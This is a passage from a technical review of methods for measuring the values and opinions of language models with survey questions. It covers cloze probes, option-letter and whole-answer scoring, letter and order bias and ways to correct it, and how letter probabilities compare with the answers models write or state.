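In their main experiment, Choenni and colleagues trained the model a little further and checked which answers changed. They used 2,000 sentences at a time from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, as well as English news. Training on the religious texts changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages involved. Training on Wikipedia and the news changed between 7% and 35%. Of the three news sources, Reuters, included as the politically neutral one, tended to change the most answers.

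Only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. The researchers also identified the training sentences that most influenced the changes. When training in different languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of one another, so the researchers suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause. Many scores were probably close to zero to begin with, so almost any further training could change their sign, and an answer that flips after training on 2,000 sentences of neutral news is weak evidence that the model holds a value.

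### Synonyms that take probability away

A model might also complete the sentence about free time with "essential", "vital" or "crucial", none of which adds to the score for "important". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem in left-to-right models in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model that hasn't seen the options gives much of its probability to "bathtub", so "whirlpool bath" can score lower than "puddle", another option, even though the model has, in effect, the right answer.

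Their remedy resembles Kurita and colleagues' correction. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a stock phrase, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on one set of commonsense questions and from 33% to 58% on a set of science questions. On a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, however, accuracy fell from 58% to 54%.

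Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can change the winner. All the unlisted synonyms together can hold no more than the probability that lies outside the listed answers. If this is less than the gap between the top two answers, the winner is safe:

$$1 - \sum_{a} P(a) < P(\text{top}) - P(\text{second})$$

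The free-time example fails this test because 68% of the probability lies outside the two words and the gap between them is only 28 points. It is unlikely that most of the 68% means "unimportant", but the score cannot rule it out. Passing the test would show only which answer wins. That is not enough for researchers who compare the model's shares with a country's, because any synonym with some probability can change the shares.

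Showing the model the options largely solves the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt included the options and two solved examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. But including the options made some base models less accurate. For the models it made more accurate, Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally reduced accuracy. A correction that works for a cloze probe may therefore make results worse when the options are in the prompt.

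All these studies could check their methods against correct answers, but a question about the importance of free time has none, so researchers can't choose a score based on accuracy.

### Scoring whole answers

Left-to-right models allow a method between letters and single words, which is to score the full text of each answer, such as "not at all important". As with two-digit numbers, the software multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens, which amounts to adding their log probabilities. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers are at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens $T$, as *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) does when scoring each answer to a question $q$ without showing the others:

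$$L(a) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid q, x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the answer's token number $t$, and $x_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of tokens can change a distribution a lot. Suppose "very important" has two tokens with log probabilities that sum to −1.2, and "not at all important" has four that sum to −2.7. The totals give shares of 82% and 18%. The averages are −0.6 and −0.675, which give 52% and 48%. Averaging can be a sensible way to choose the top answer, but the 52% is not the probability of anything the model would write, and it is hard to justify comparing it with the percentage of Swedes who chose that answer.

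In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) applied whole-answer scoring to the WVS. She developed her World Values Benchmark during an internship at Google in 2022 and tested it on PaLM, which Google has since retired. For each question, she scored every answer and rescaled the scores to add up to one. She averaged the resulting distributions over 6 to 20 paraphrases of the question, because even capitalizing "God" could change them.

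The averages still leaned towards some phrases whatever the question was. PaLM favoured "very important" and sometimes gave answers containing "rather" almost no probability. Johnson therefore estimated each answer's probability in neutral contexts and divided by it:

$$D(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)\,/\,P(a \mid \text{neutral})}{\sum_b P(b \mid q)\,/\,P(b \mid \text{neutral})}$$

With only two answers, this is the same as subtracting the neutral score in a cloze probe. On the question about the importance of religion, it roughly halved the share of "very important".

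Johnson describes this step in two ways. In one passage it consists only of the division and rescaling, while in another the human frequencies from the WVS also replace the model's own preferences. The second would be a serious problem, because the scores would already contain survey data when they were compared with the survey.

The benchmark keeps scales of up to four points, but Johnson reduced ten-point scales to two categories because PaLM could not spread its probability sensibly over ten. She also noticed that removing an unpopular answer could change the balance between the others. In her example, removing "not at all important" lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%. If each answer were scored separately, rescaling the remaining scores would keep their ratios fixed, so the model's probabilities must have depended on the list of options.

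On individual questions such as belief in hell, PaLM was closest to the United States, but its position on the cultural map was near Spain and Luxembourg. That position depended on the method. For the 62-billion-parameter version, the traditional–secular coordinate was 0.29 with single prompts, 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.78 after the correction. The coordinate on the other axis fell from 0.85 to 0.64, towards the survival end. All the prompts were in English.

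### Letters, words and whole answers compared

| | Option letters | Cloze probe | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the options in the prompt? | Yes | No | Either way |
| What receives the probability? | An arbitrary label | A meaningful word | The answer's full text |
| Which answers count? | All of them | The two poles | All of them |
| Main distortion | Preference for a letter or position | Word frequency and synonyms | Length and favourite phrases |
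| Answers of several tokens | The letter stands for them | Do not fit a single blank | Fit, but their length matters |
| Suitable models | Left-to-right | Masked; left-to-right if the blank comes last | Left-to-right |

For questions about populations, the most serious limitation of the cloze probe is that it has only two poles. Suppose 90% of people in one country call religion very important and 10% call it rather important, while in another country the figures are reversed. Merging the two answers gives 100% for both countries, so a two-word score cannot distinguish them, even after correcting for word frequency. Probes that score answer letters or whole answers keep the full scale, at least for questions with few options.

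Translation is also harder for cloze probes. When a multiple-choice question is translated, the answer letters can stay the same, but a translated cloze sentence has to contain the right word in a form that fits the grammar. Arora and colleagues machine-translated each sentence with the word in place, then located the word and blanked it out. Native speakers of six of the languages rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. The average score for meaning was 4.7, but Bengali got only 4.0. The researchers also tried adding synonyms for each word, but the results were rarely grammatical, and many of the synonyms were phrases too long for the blank.

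Scoring whole answers avoids both the arbitrary letters and the single blank, but it requires the model's probability for text that the researcher supplies, which in practice mostly means using open-weight models. With these models, a researcher can also run the letter method and check whether the two distributions agree.

### The missing test for a WEIRD tilt

Arora and colleagues compared the models' answers in each language with survey results from that language's country, so they didn't test whether the models lean towards WEIRD values. Testing that would require checking, for instance, whether the Urdu answers were closer to American or German opinion than to Pakistani opinion. They also ran no probes in English, and none of their 13 countries is mainly English-speaking. The weak correlations they found are compatible with a Western tilt, some other tilt, or noise.

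Later papers have nevertheless cited them for such a result. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, credits them with finding "Western-biased associations in pretrained representations". Their paper does mention earlier work in which GPT-3 altered texts towards American values, but that work used a different model and method.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) directly compares Western and Arab culture, using XLM-R among other models. In Arabic, the models recognised Western entities better than Arab ones, but the gap was much smaller in English. This is evidence that the models are more familiar with Western culture, but not that they reproduce Western opinions on divorce or religion.

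Jeripity Venkata also rightly notes that cloze probes test associations in masked models, not the advice people get from today's assistants.

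## Correcting for letter and order preferences

Option letters avoid the word-frequency problem of cloze probes but have a similar one. Models assign more probability to some labels or positions than to others, regardless of which answer appears there. This is called letter bias, or A-bias when the favored letter is "A".

A question with two answers is enough to measure a model's preference for a letter or position. Suppose a model must give a person's sex, and it assigns "male" a probability of 0.7 when "male" is option A and 0.4 when it is option B. A researcher who used only one order would report either 70% or 40% male, depending on the order. Averaging the two probabilities gives "male" a share of 0.55, and the distribution calculated this way is called the order-averaged distribution.

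The same two runs also give the letter bias. In the second order "female" is option A and gets 0.6, so the letter A averages (0.7 + 0.6)/2, or 0.65. A model that ignored the letters would give A exactly half, so the A-bias is 0.15. For a question with $k$ options, and with $\bar{P}(\text{A})$ as the probability of A averaged over the orders,

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

### Census questions for 43 models

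This definition comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which measured A-bias in 43 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4. The researchers used 25 questions about facts such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The human answers came from about 3.2 million people. The prompt followed Santurkar and colleagues' format. The researchers ran every possible order of the answer options for questions with up to six options, and up to 5,000 orders for questions with more. Cost limited them to 50 orders for OpenAI's models.

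In the first test, the answers appeared only in census order. Americans are split almost evenly by sex, but nearly all answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. The base models spread their probability across the answers by about the same amount on both questions. The spread depended mostly on the model, and larger models gave more even answers whatever the question.

Letter bias explained much of this. All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the letter A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Post-trained models were about as biased toward A as base models.

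After order averaging, the differences between base models nearly vanished. At every size and on every question, their entropy was close to 1, the value for a perfectly even spread. Post-trained models varied more between questions, but most of their answer distributions were still more even than those in the census.

The researchers then compared each model with the whole census, with each of the 50 states, and with a uniform baseline that gives every option the same probability. Every model was closer to the uniform baseline than to any human population. GPT-4 was closest to the human data, but it was closer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

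The models gave even answers about a stranger's sex, which is arguably right, but also about whether she gave birth last year, which is wrong. Telling the open-weight models to answer as if they lived in an American household didn't help.

### What averaging can hide

A near-uniform average can mean either that the model has no preference between the answers or that a much stronger letter preference masks the one it has.

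The table below is an arithmetic check with invented logits. One of two answers has a 1-logit advantage, which alone would give it a probability of 73%. Whichever answer is labeled A also gains the amount in the first column.

| Preference for A (logits) | Answer's share as option A | Answer's share as option B | A-bias | Average of the probabilities | Average of the logits, then softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
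| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.19 | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 0.34 | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 0.47 | 52% | 73% |

In the last row, the logit difference in favour of the answer is 1 + 4 = 5 when it is option A and 1 − 4 = −3 when it is option B. The usual method averages the two probabilities, which gives 0.52 and makes the model look almost indifferent. Averaging the two logit differences instead preserves the model's preference, giving 1, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.73.

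Averaging probabilities can never make answers sharper, because the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) averaged over answer orders on exam questions and got much flatter distributions.

This weakens part of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' result. Their smallest models had such a strong bias toward the letter A that the averaged answers would have looked uniform whether or not the models preferred any answer. But many of the distributions from the largest base models were close to uniform before averaging, and letter bias can't easily explain that across 25 unrelated questions.

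The table also shows why a study that reports an order-averaged distribution should report the letter bias next to it. With two options, A-bias cannot exceed 0.5. At 0.47, the averaged shares carry little information about the answers, while at 0.19 the loss is only four points.

### Why divided groups look closest

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, its similarity to a group depends almost entirely on how evenly the group answers. Suppose a model gives each of four options 25%, while one group answers 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and a second answers 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. You would have to move 10% of the model's probability to match the first group and 45% to match the second, so the model looks far more "aligned" with the first. But a third group with the opposite opinions to the first, at 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, would also be 10% away, so you can't tell from the score which opinions the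 model shares.

In the census data, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a state's population answered, the closer the models seemed to be to it. They then repeated the analysis on the surveys that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used, with those studies' similarity scores. The Santurkar set had about 1,500 Pew questions and 60 American groups, and the Durmus set had about 2,300 questions from Pew's global surveys and the WVS, and 60 countries. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. The remaining models were all closer to a uniform distribution than to any group or country, and similarity again rose with the evenness of the human answers.

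This is another possible explanation for several of Santurkar and colleagues' findings. Base models had seemed closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and these are the groups whose answers are spread most evenly within income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and the widowed, whom the models had seemed to represent badly, have the least evenly spread answers in their categories. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the reported shift of RLHF models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups may also come from letter and order bias, but they have weaker evidence for this. On the Pew questions, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the trend before averaging.

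For the WEIRD question, this means that a country can top a similarity ranking because its people disagree with one another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues never tested Anthropic's model, so they did not show that this produced Durmus and colleagues' result. But anyone who finds that a model resembles Canada or Australia has to rule out this explanation.

### Do newer models still answer evenly?

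The three exceptions were also the models with the most training compute in the study, which is a reason to doubt that the pattern holds for today's models. Liu and colleagues' WVS results are another reason, since their post-trained models' answer distributions were much too concentrated rather than too even.

If a model puts all its probability on one option, its distance from a country is the share of people who chose something else. That distance depends on the content of the answer, and a model this sharp does not end up closer to divided populations. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found the reverse of the entropy pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was prompted to answer as members of various demographic groups. The more evenly people answered a question, the more groups the model failed to match, whereas a model with uniform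 answers would have done best on those questions.

The broadest newer test against a uniform baseline is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who gave 45 models questions from 20 datasets, including the Pew and WVS questions above. The prompt described the population, and the score measures how much of the distance between the uniform baseline and the human answers a model closes:

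$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from model to humans}}{\text{distance from uniform to humans}}\right)$$

A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than a uniform distribution. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9 from its letter probabilities. Ten models scored below zero. The highest score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote out percentages instead.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The gain shrank as human disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. They attribute the loss to training that rewards a single best response. However, the comparison is confounded because they took the base models' distributions from answer letters and the post-trained models' distributions from written percentages.

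None of these studies applies order averaging to a 2026 model's letter probabilities on opinion questions, so the claim that answers are near-uniform after averaging is untested for current models. If a model puts most of its probability on one answer in each order but also has a strong letter preference, averaging would flatten its answer distribution and the entropy problem would return.

Whether current models have a strong letter preference is easier to check. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to exam questions from A through to D and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy:

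| Model | Direct answer, English | Step-by-step reasoning, English | Largest gap in another language, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The first column, the closest to reading a letter straight after the question, supports this only loosely because Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-8B. Reasoning before the answer helped most models, but the letter method usually measures the probabilities before any reasoning. The last column matters when comparing a model's values between languages. If position barely affects GPT-5.2's answers in English but affects them more in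 Chinese, position bias alone can make its answers differ between the two languages.

Tests on exam questions probably understate how much letter and order preferences distort survey answers. If a model prefers the right answer by 8 logits, a preference of 4 logits for another answer's letter still leaves the right answer with at least 98% of the probability. But if it prefers "rather important" to "very important" by only 1 logit, the same letter preference puts whichever option has that letter ahead. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letter preference mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than two points, which is therefore only mildly reassuring for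 surveys.

### Labels, positions and human habits

A model can favor an answer because of its letter or its position in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two effects by shuffling letters and positions independently in a group of base models. Both mattered on most questions, but the letter mattered more, especially in small models. They suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which is even more common there, the small models preferred "I". Word frequency similarly gives "no" an advantage over "abundant" in a cloze probe. Using letters of similar frequency in written English, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter preference somewhat, but position then had more influence on the models' answers.

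Zheng and colleagues also traced most of the bias in 20 models to labels, but the models differed in which label they chose too often. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose A 22.5% of the time and C 32.3%. A study that measures only a bias toward A can therefore miss a preference for another letter.

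People have order preferences too. They tend to pick early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested whether models do the same by putting 62 WVS questions to nine post-trained models and reversing the answer lists. "Very important" kept its label, 1, when it moved from first place to last, so any change came from position. All nine models chose the same answer more often when it came last, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

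The models thus behaved like people in an oral interview, although they had the list in writing. However, people tend to move to the middle of the scale when an interviewer removes "don't know", and none of the models did this consistently. The models also varied widely in stability. After the reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution on 69% of the questions and Llama-3.2-1B on none.

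*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises two studies that found even less resemblance. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models generally did not share human response biases. RLHF made models less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't, such as typing errors. Braun tried 37,975 question variations and found that models leaned towards "No" in English, whereas people tend to agree.

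A preference for "yes", "no" or "agree" needs separate treatment because it follows the word when the options are reordered. Questionnaires detect it by including statements that point in opposite directions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires by Meyer and colleagues. In people, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as they should. In models the correlation was +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite as well. An order-averaged distribution for a single agree–disagree question would not reveal this preference.

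### Choosing a remedy

Telling the model about the problem doesn't fix it. Zheng and colleagues added a note to GPT-3.5-Turbo's instructions that the options were in random order, and the bias stayed about the same. Rewording the question isn't enough either. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) used several prompt templates and found that option order and labels still changed the values it measured. The methods that do work differ mainly in how much computation they need and in what they assume.

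| Method | Runs for a four-option question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | Ten options would need 3,628,800 |
| Cyclic orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) | 4 | Breaks up ordered scales |
| Original and reversed order | 2 | Does not balance the ends against the middle |
| A random order in each run | Any number | Adds noise when the number is small |
| Estimated label preference | About 1.15 on average | Assumes the preference is the same for every question |

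Cyclic orders put each answer once under each letter, which is enough to cancel a fixed letter preference when answers are compared. But survey scales run from more to less, and cyclic orders break that sequence, producing lists such as "Not much, Not at all, A great deal, A fair amount". Many researchers therefore use only the original and the reversed scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved the average answer of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, or 1.8 points on a ten-point WVS question. To correct for this, the study reversed the scale in half of its runs.

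Averaging the results from the original and reversed answer orders removes the tilt towards one end of the scale, but it can distort the spread. For example, a model with no opinion might give the letter A 40% and the other three letters 20% each. The first answer on the scale then gets 40% in the original order, and the last answer gets 40% in the reversed order. The average is 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, so the model looks slightly polarized. Reversal may be good enough for finding a position on the cultural map, which uses average answers, but it is riskier for comparing whole distributions.

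Zheng and colleagues' own method, PriDe, estimates the label preference and divides it out. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{answer under that letter})$$

The software runs a small share of the questions, say 5%, with the answers in all cyclic orders. For each question, it averages each letter's log probability over these orders. Each answer appears under each letter once, so the answers contribute equally to every letter's average. Their contributions cancel when a softmax turns the averages into a prior, which estimates the model's preference for each letter. The software averages these priors over the sampled questions. It then runs each remaining question once, divides each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescales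 the results to sum to 1.

In the example about the person's sex, the prior is 65% for A and 35% for B. In the first order, "male" was option A with probability 0.7 and "female" was option B with probability 0.3. Dividing each probability by the prior for its letter gives 1.07 and 0.86, so the share of "male" is 55.5%, almost the same as the 55% from ordinary averaging. The two methods give noticeably different results only when the letter preference is strong.

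PriDe's product is a sum in logits, which the arithmetic check above assumes. If this assumption holds, averaging the logits by answer recovers the model's preference. It may fail, for example if the model sometimes ignores the question and just writes "A", and then neither kind of average gives the right shares. With two options and two orders, a researcher can't test the assumption, because two unknown preferences always fit two measurements exactly. With four options and four cyclic orders, there are 12 independent measurements and only 6 unknowns, so a researcher can check how well the sum fits before relying on it.

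A prior from one type of question may also be wrong for another. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carried over reasonably well between exam subjects, but they didn't test opinion questions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most order effects were small, but GPT-5 mini moved by up to 23 points towards the last option in yes/no questions and by up to 16 points towards the first when it restated its view in open form. Using a prior from one of these formats to correct the other would have increased the bias.

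Which average to use depends on its purpose. Averaged probabilities describe how the model would answer if users listed the options in random order. Averaged logits estimate the model's preferences without the influence of the letters, but they require a nonzero probability estimate for every option. If an option never appears in 100 sampled replies, its estimated log probability is minus infinity, which makes the average unusable. For models that return only text, one can still reorder the options and count the answers.

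Studies do not yet routinely vary the order of the options. Didenko and colleagues built a benchmark for the two axes of the cultural map from 224 two-option scenarios and ran it on 20 models, 30 or more times per scenario, always in the same order. In 129 of the 141 items whose direction they could classify, the second option was the one that raises the score. A model that favours second options would therefore score higher on both axes, and repeating the scenarios in the same order would not reveal this bias. They plan to rerun the benchmark in both orders and check whether models choose the first and second options equally often, and how often a model changes its answer when the options swap places. Neither check requires the scenarios to have correct answers.

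## Comparing letter probabilities with written and stated answers

A model's most likely letter may not match the answer it would write, even after averaging over option orders removes one distortion from the letter probabilities. Researchers check this by letting the model finish its reply and comparing the written answer with the most likely letter.

### Does the model write the likeliest letter?

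Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, ran this check on six post-trained models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral. They took 414 questions about public issues from Santurkar and colleagues' Pew set and asked each one ten times, shuffling the options. Each time, they recorded the most likely letter and also had the model write a reply by choosing the most likely token at each step. Simple text matching assigned only 55% of the replies to the right option, so the researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier, which reached 99%.

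The most likely letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates than the Llama models. Chance can't explain the mismatches, because the software always chose the most likely token. If that token had been an option letter, the reply would have started with it. So a mismatch usually means that another word, such as "Sure" or "I", was more likely than any letter, and the letter method picked the most likely of several replies that the model would not have given.

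Refusals account for some of the mismatches, but many remained even without them. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the questions, either by choosing "Refused" or by declining in its own words, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. Santurkar and colleagues had found low refusal rates, but looked only at the letter for "Refused".

The mismatch also depended on the wording of the instructions. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced it in five of the six. Showing them an example of the format could skew the letter probabilities. One of Santurkar and colleagues' templates contains a dummy question with the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". With this template, "C" was Llama 2 70B's most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues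 changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C", both the letters and the written answers shifted towards A and B. A template that works for exam questions can therefore change a model's apparent opinions.

In five of the six models, written answers also varied less than letter probabilities when the options were shuffled. Some of this stability may come from refusals, since a model that declines a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. But Llama 2 7B's written answers were also more accurate on exam questions, with 41.0% correct compared with 34.9% for its letter probabilities.

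### Fixed prefixes and reasoning models

Better models do not always solve this problem by themselves. It declined from 7B to 70B among these six models, all from 2023, but some newer small models still have it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of the questions in a broad exam benchmark.

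They then started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letters after it. The share of valid letters rose to 99.3%. For Phi-4-14B it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so the prefix doesn't always work. Across eight models, average accuracy by the letters rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, and the models' confidence better matched how often they were right. Just asking the models to answer with a letter helped less reliably.

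Higher accuracy is good evidence that the prefix brings the letter probabilities closer to the intended answer, but opinion questions have no correct answers against which to measure accuracy. A prefix also makes it hard for a model to decline to answer. If a model would normally refuse to say whether abortion is justifiable, the letter probabilities after "my answer is" describe an opinion that its users would never see.

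For reasoning models, researchers read the letter probabilities after the reasoning, which brings back the problem that one piece of reasoning can make a model look certain. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles images and text reasoned about and answered the same question several times in a row. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 100%, although the model had not become more accurate. The researchers also see a weaker form of this effect in ordinary reasoning that builds towards a conclusion.

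Reasoning also doesn't generally bring simulated answers closer to people's. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent gain in two Qwen 3 models, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or diversity between direct and step-by-step answers. When Hu and colleagues gave four models more reasoning, two scores rose and two fell, all by less than 1.5 points out of 100. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Averages* that reasoning made the match worse in a simulated shopping survey. The distance from the human answers was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with a prescribed structure. The researchers suspect that reasoning narrows the model's answers by committing it to one justification.

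*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested three reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, and the answers stayed just as uniform. This suggests that the models lose variety during training, not while writing out their reasoning, though the test is imperfect because they had not been trained to answer without reasoning.

### Getting percentages from text

When researchers don't trust the letter probabilities, or can't get them, they have three main alternatives. They can ask the model for a single choice many times and count the answers, collect free-form replies and have a judge sort them into options, or ask the model to state the percentages.

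Counting single choices helps more with getting estimates from models whose probabilities are unavailable than with making those estimates accurate. If the prompt and temperature are the same, the model doesn't reason, and the replies consist of letters, the counts approach the option-letter probabilities as the number of requests grows. The counts are therefore also too concentrated on one or two answers. Moon and colleagues simulated 52 young Koreans who had said in 2010 which instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. With four of the ten models, the simulated buyers bought noodles every time. For the number of packs, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human answers as a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every promotion. The other models, including GPT-5.2, were even further away. This baseline is hard to beat because the promotions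 had little effect on people, but several models did beat it for the choice of brand.

Sorting free replies into the answer options comes closest to measuring what users read. The model never sees the options, so it can't prefer one for its position, but the judge that sorts the replies can misclassify them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared its language-model judge with a human annotator on 200 replies. The two agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that tends to read vague replies as "a fair amount" could make the model's replies seem to agree more than they do.

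A model can state a distribution in response to a single request, but that distribution can differ greatly from its letter probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told models the probability of heads and asked them to simulate a flip. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, "H" should get a probability of 70%, but the models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far off, even though the right ones were in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or a series of 30 flips.

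They repeated the comparison with survey data. Five models had to reproduce American groups' answers to 100 Pew questions, countries' answers to 100 questions from Durmus and colleagues' set, and American groups' answers about how likely they were to read each of 235 books. Each error below is the share of probability that would have to move to match the human answers.

| Model | Stated distribution | Series of 30 answers | Letter probabilities | Letters with adjusted temperature |
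|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku (2024) | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

The letter probabilities did worse than the uniform baseline in all three models that provided them. For GPT-4, adjusting the temperature removed half of the error, which means much of the error came from overly sharp probabilities. The same adjustment hardly helped Llama 3.

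The models described a distribution better than they produced examples from it, and Meister and colleagues call this difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. In a series of 30 answers, unlike in 30 separate requests, each letter can depend on the letters already written, so the model can balance them. This may be why the series did so much better than the letter probabilities. Thirty answers is also a small sample, and even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would have had an error of 0.115.

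On the two American datasets, GPT-4's stated distributions had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how the groups would answer. Beating crowd workers is a modest standard, and Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other. Some of the models' guesses were also stereotypes. When told only to answer as Democrats, the models assigned an average of 13% to "very unlikely to read", while 33% of the Democrats' real ratings were in that category.

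Models may also round the percentages they state. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which models asked for their confidence in an answer mostly gave multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. That work concerned confidence in facts, but a model that rounded to multiples of 5 when estimating opinions would misstate the share for a view held by 2% of a population.

Different models can also state very different percentages. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 American airports. Within one model, the top five destinations settled quickly over repeated requests. But Llama models of different sizes chose the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases, and switching between these models changed the answers more than changing the prompt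 for one model did. A stated distribution that stays stable over repeated requests may therefore be specific to one model.

### Eight methods on the same surveys

Ahnert and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. They gave each model a description of a real survey respondent and asked it to predict that person's answer. The questions covered votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, as well as seven social issues from a Pew survey.

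They presented every question in four formats, with the options written in full or labelled with letters and in the original or reversed order, and checked whether a method gave the same answer in all four. The figures are again kappas.

| Method | What the researchers use | Agreement, 7–8B models | Agreement, 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | The likeliest option at the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
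| First token, restricted | The same, with all other tokens forbidden | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | The same, after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | One option, written into a fixed data format | 0.49 | 0.74 |
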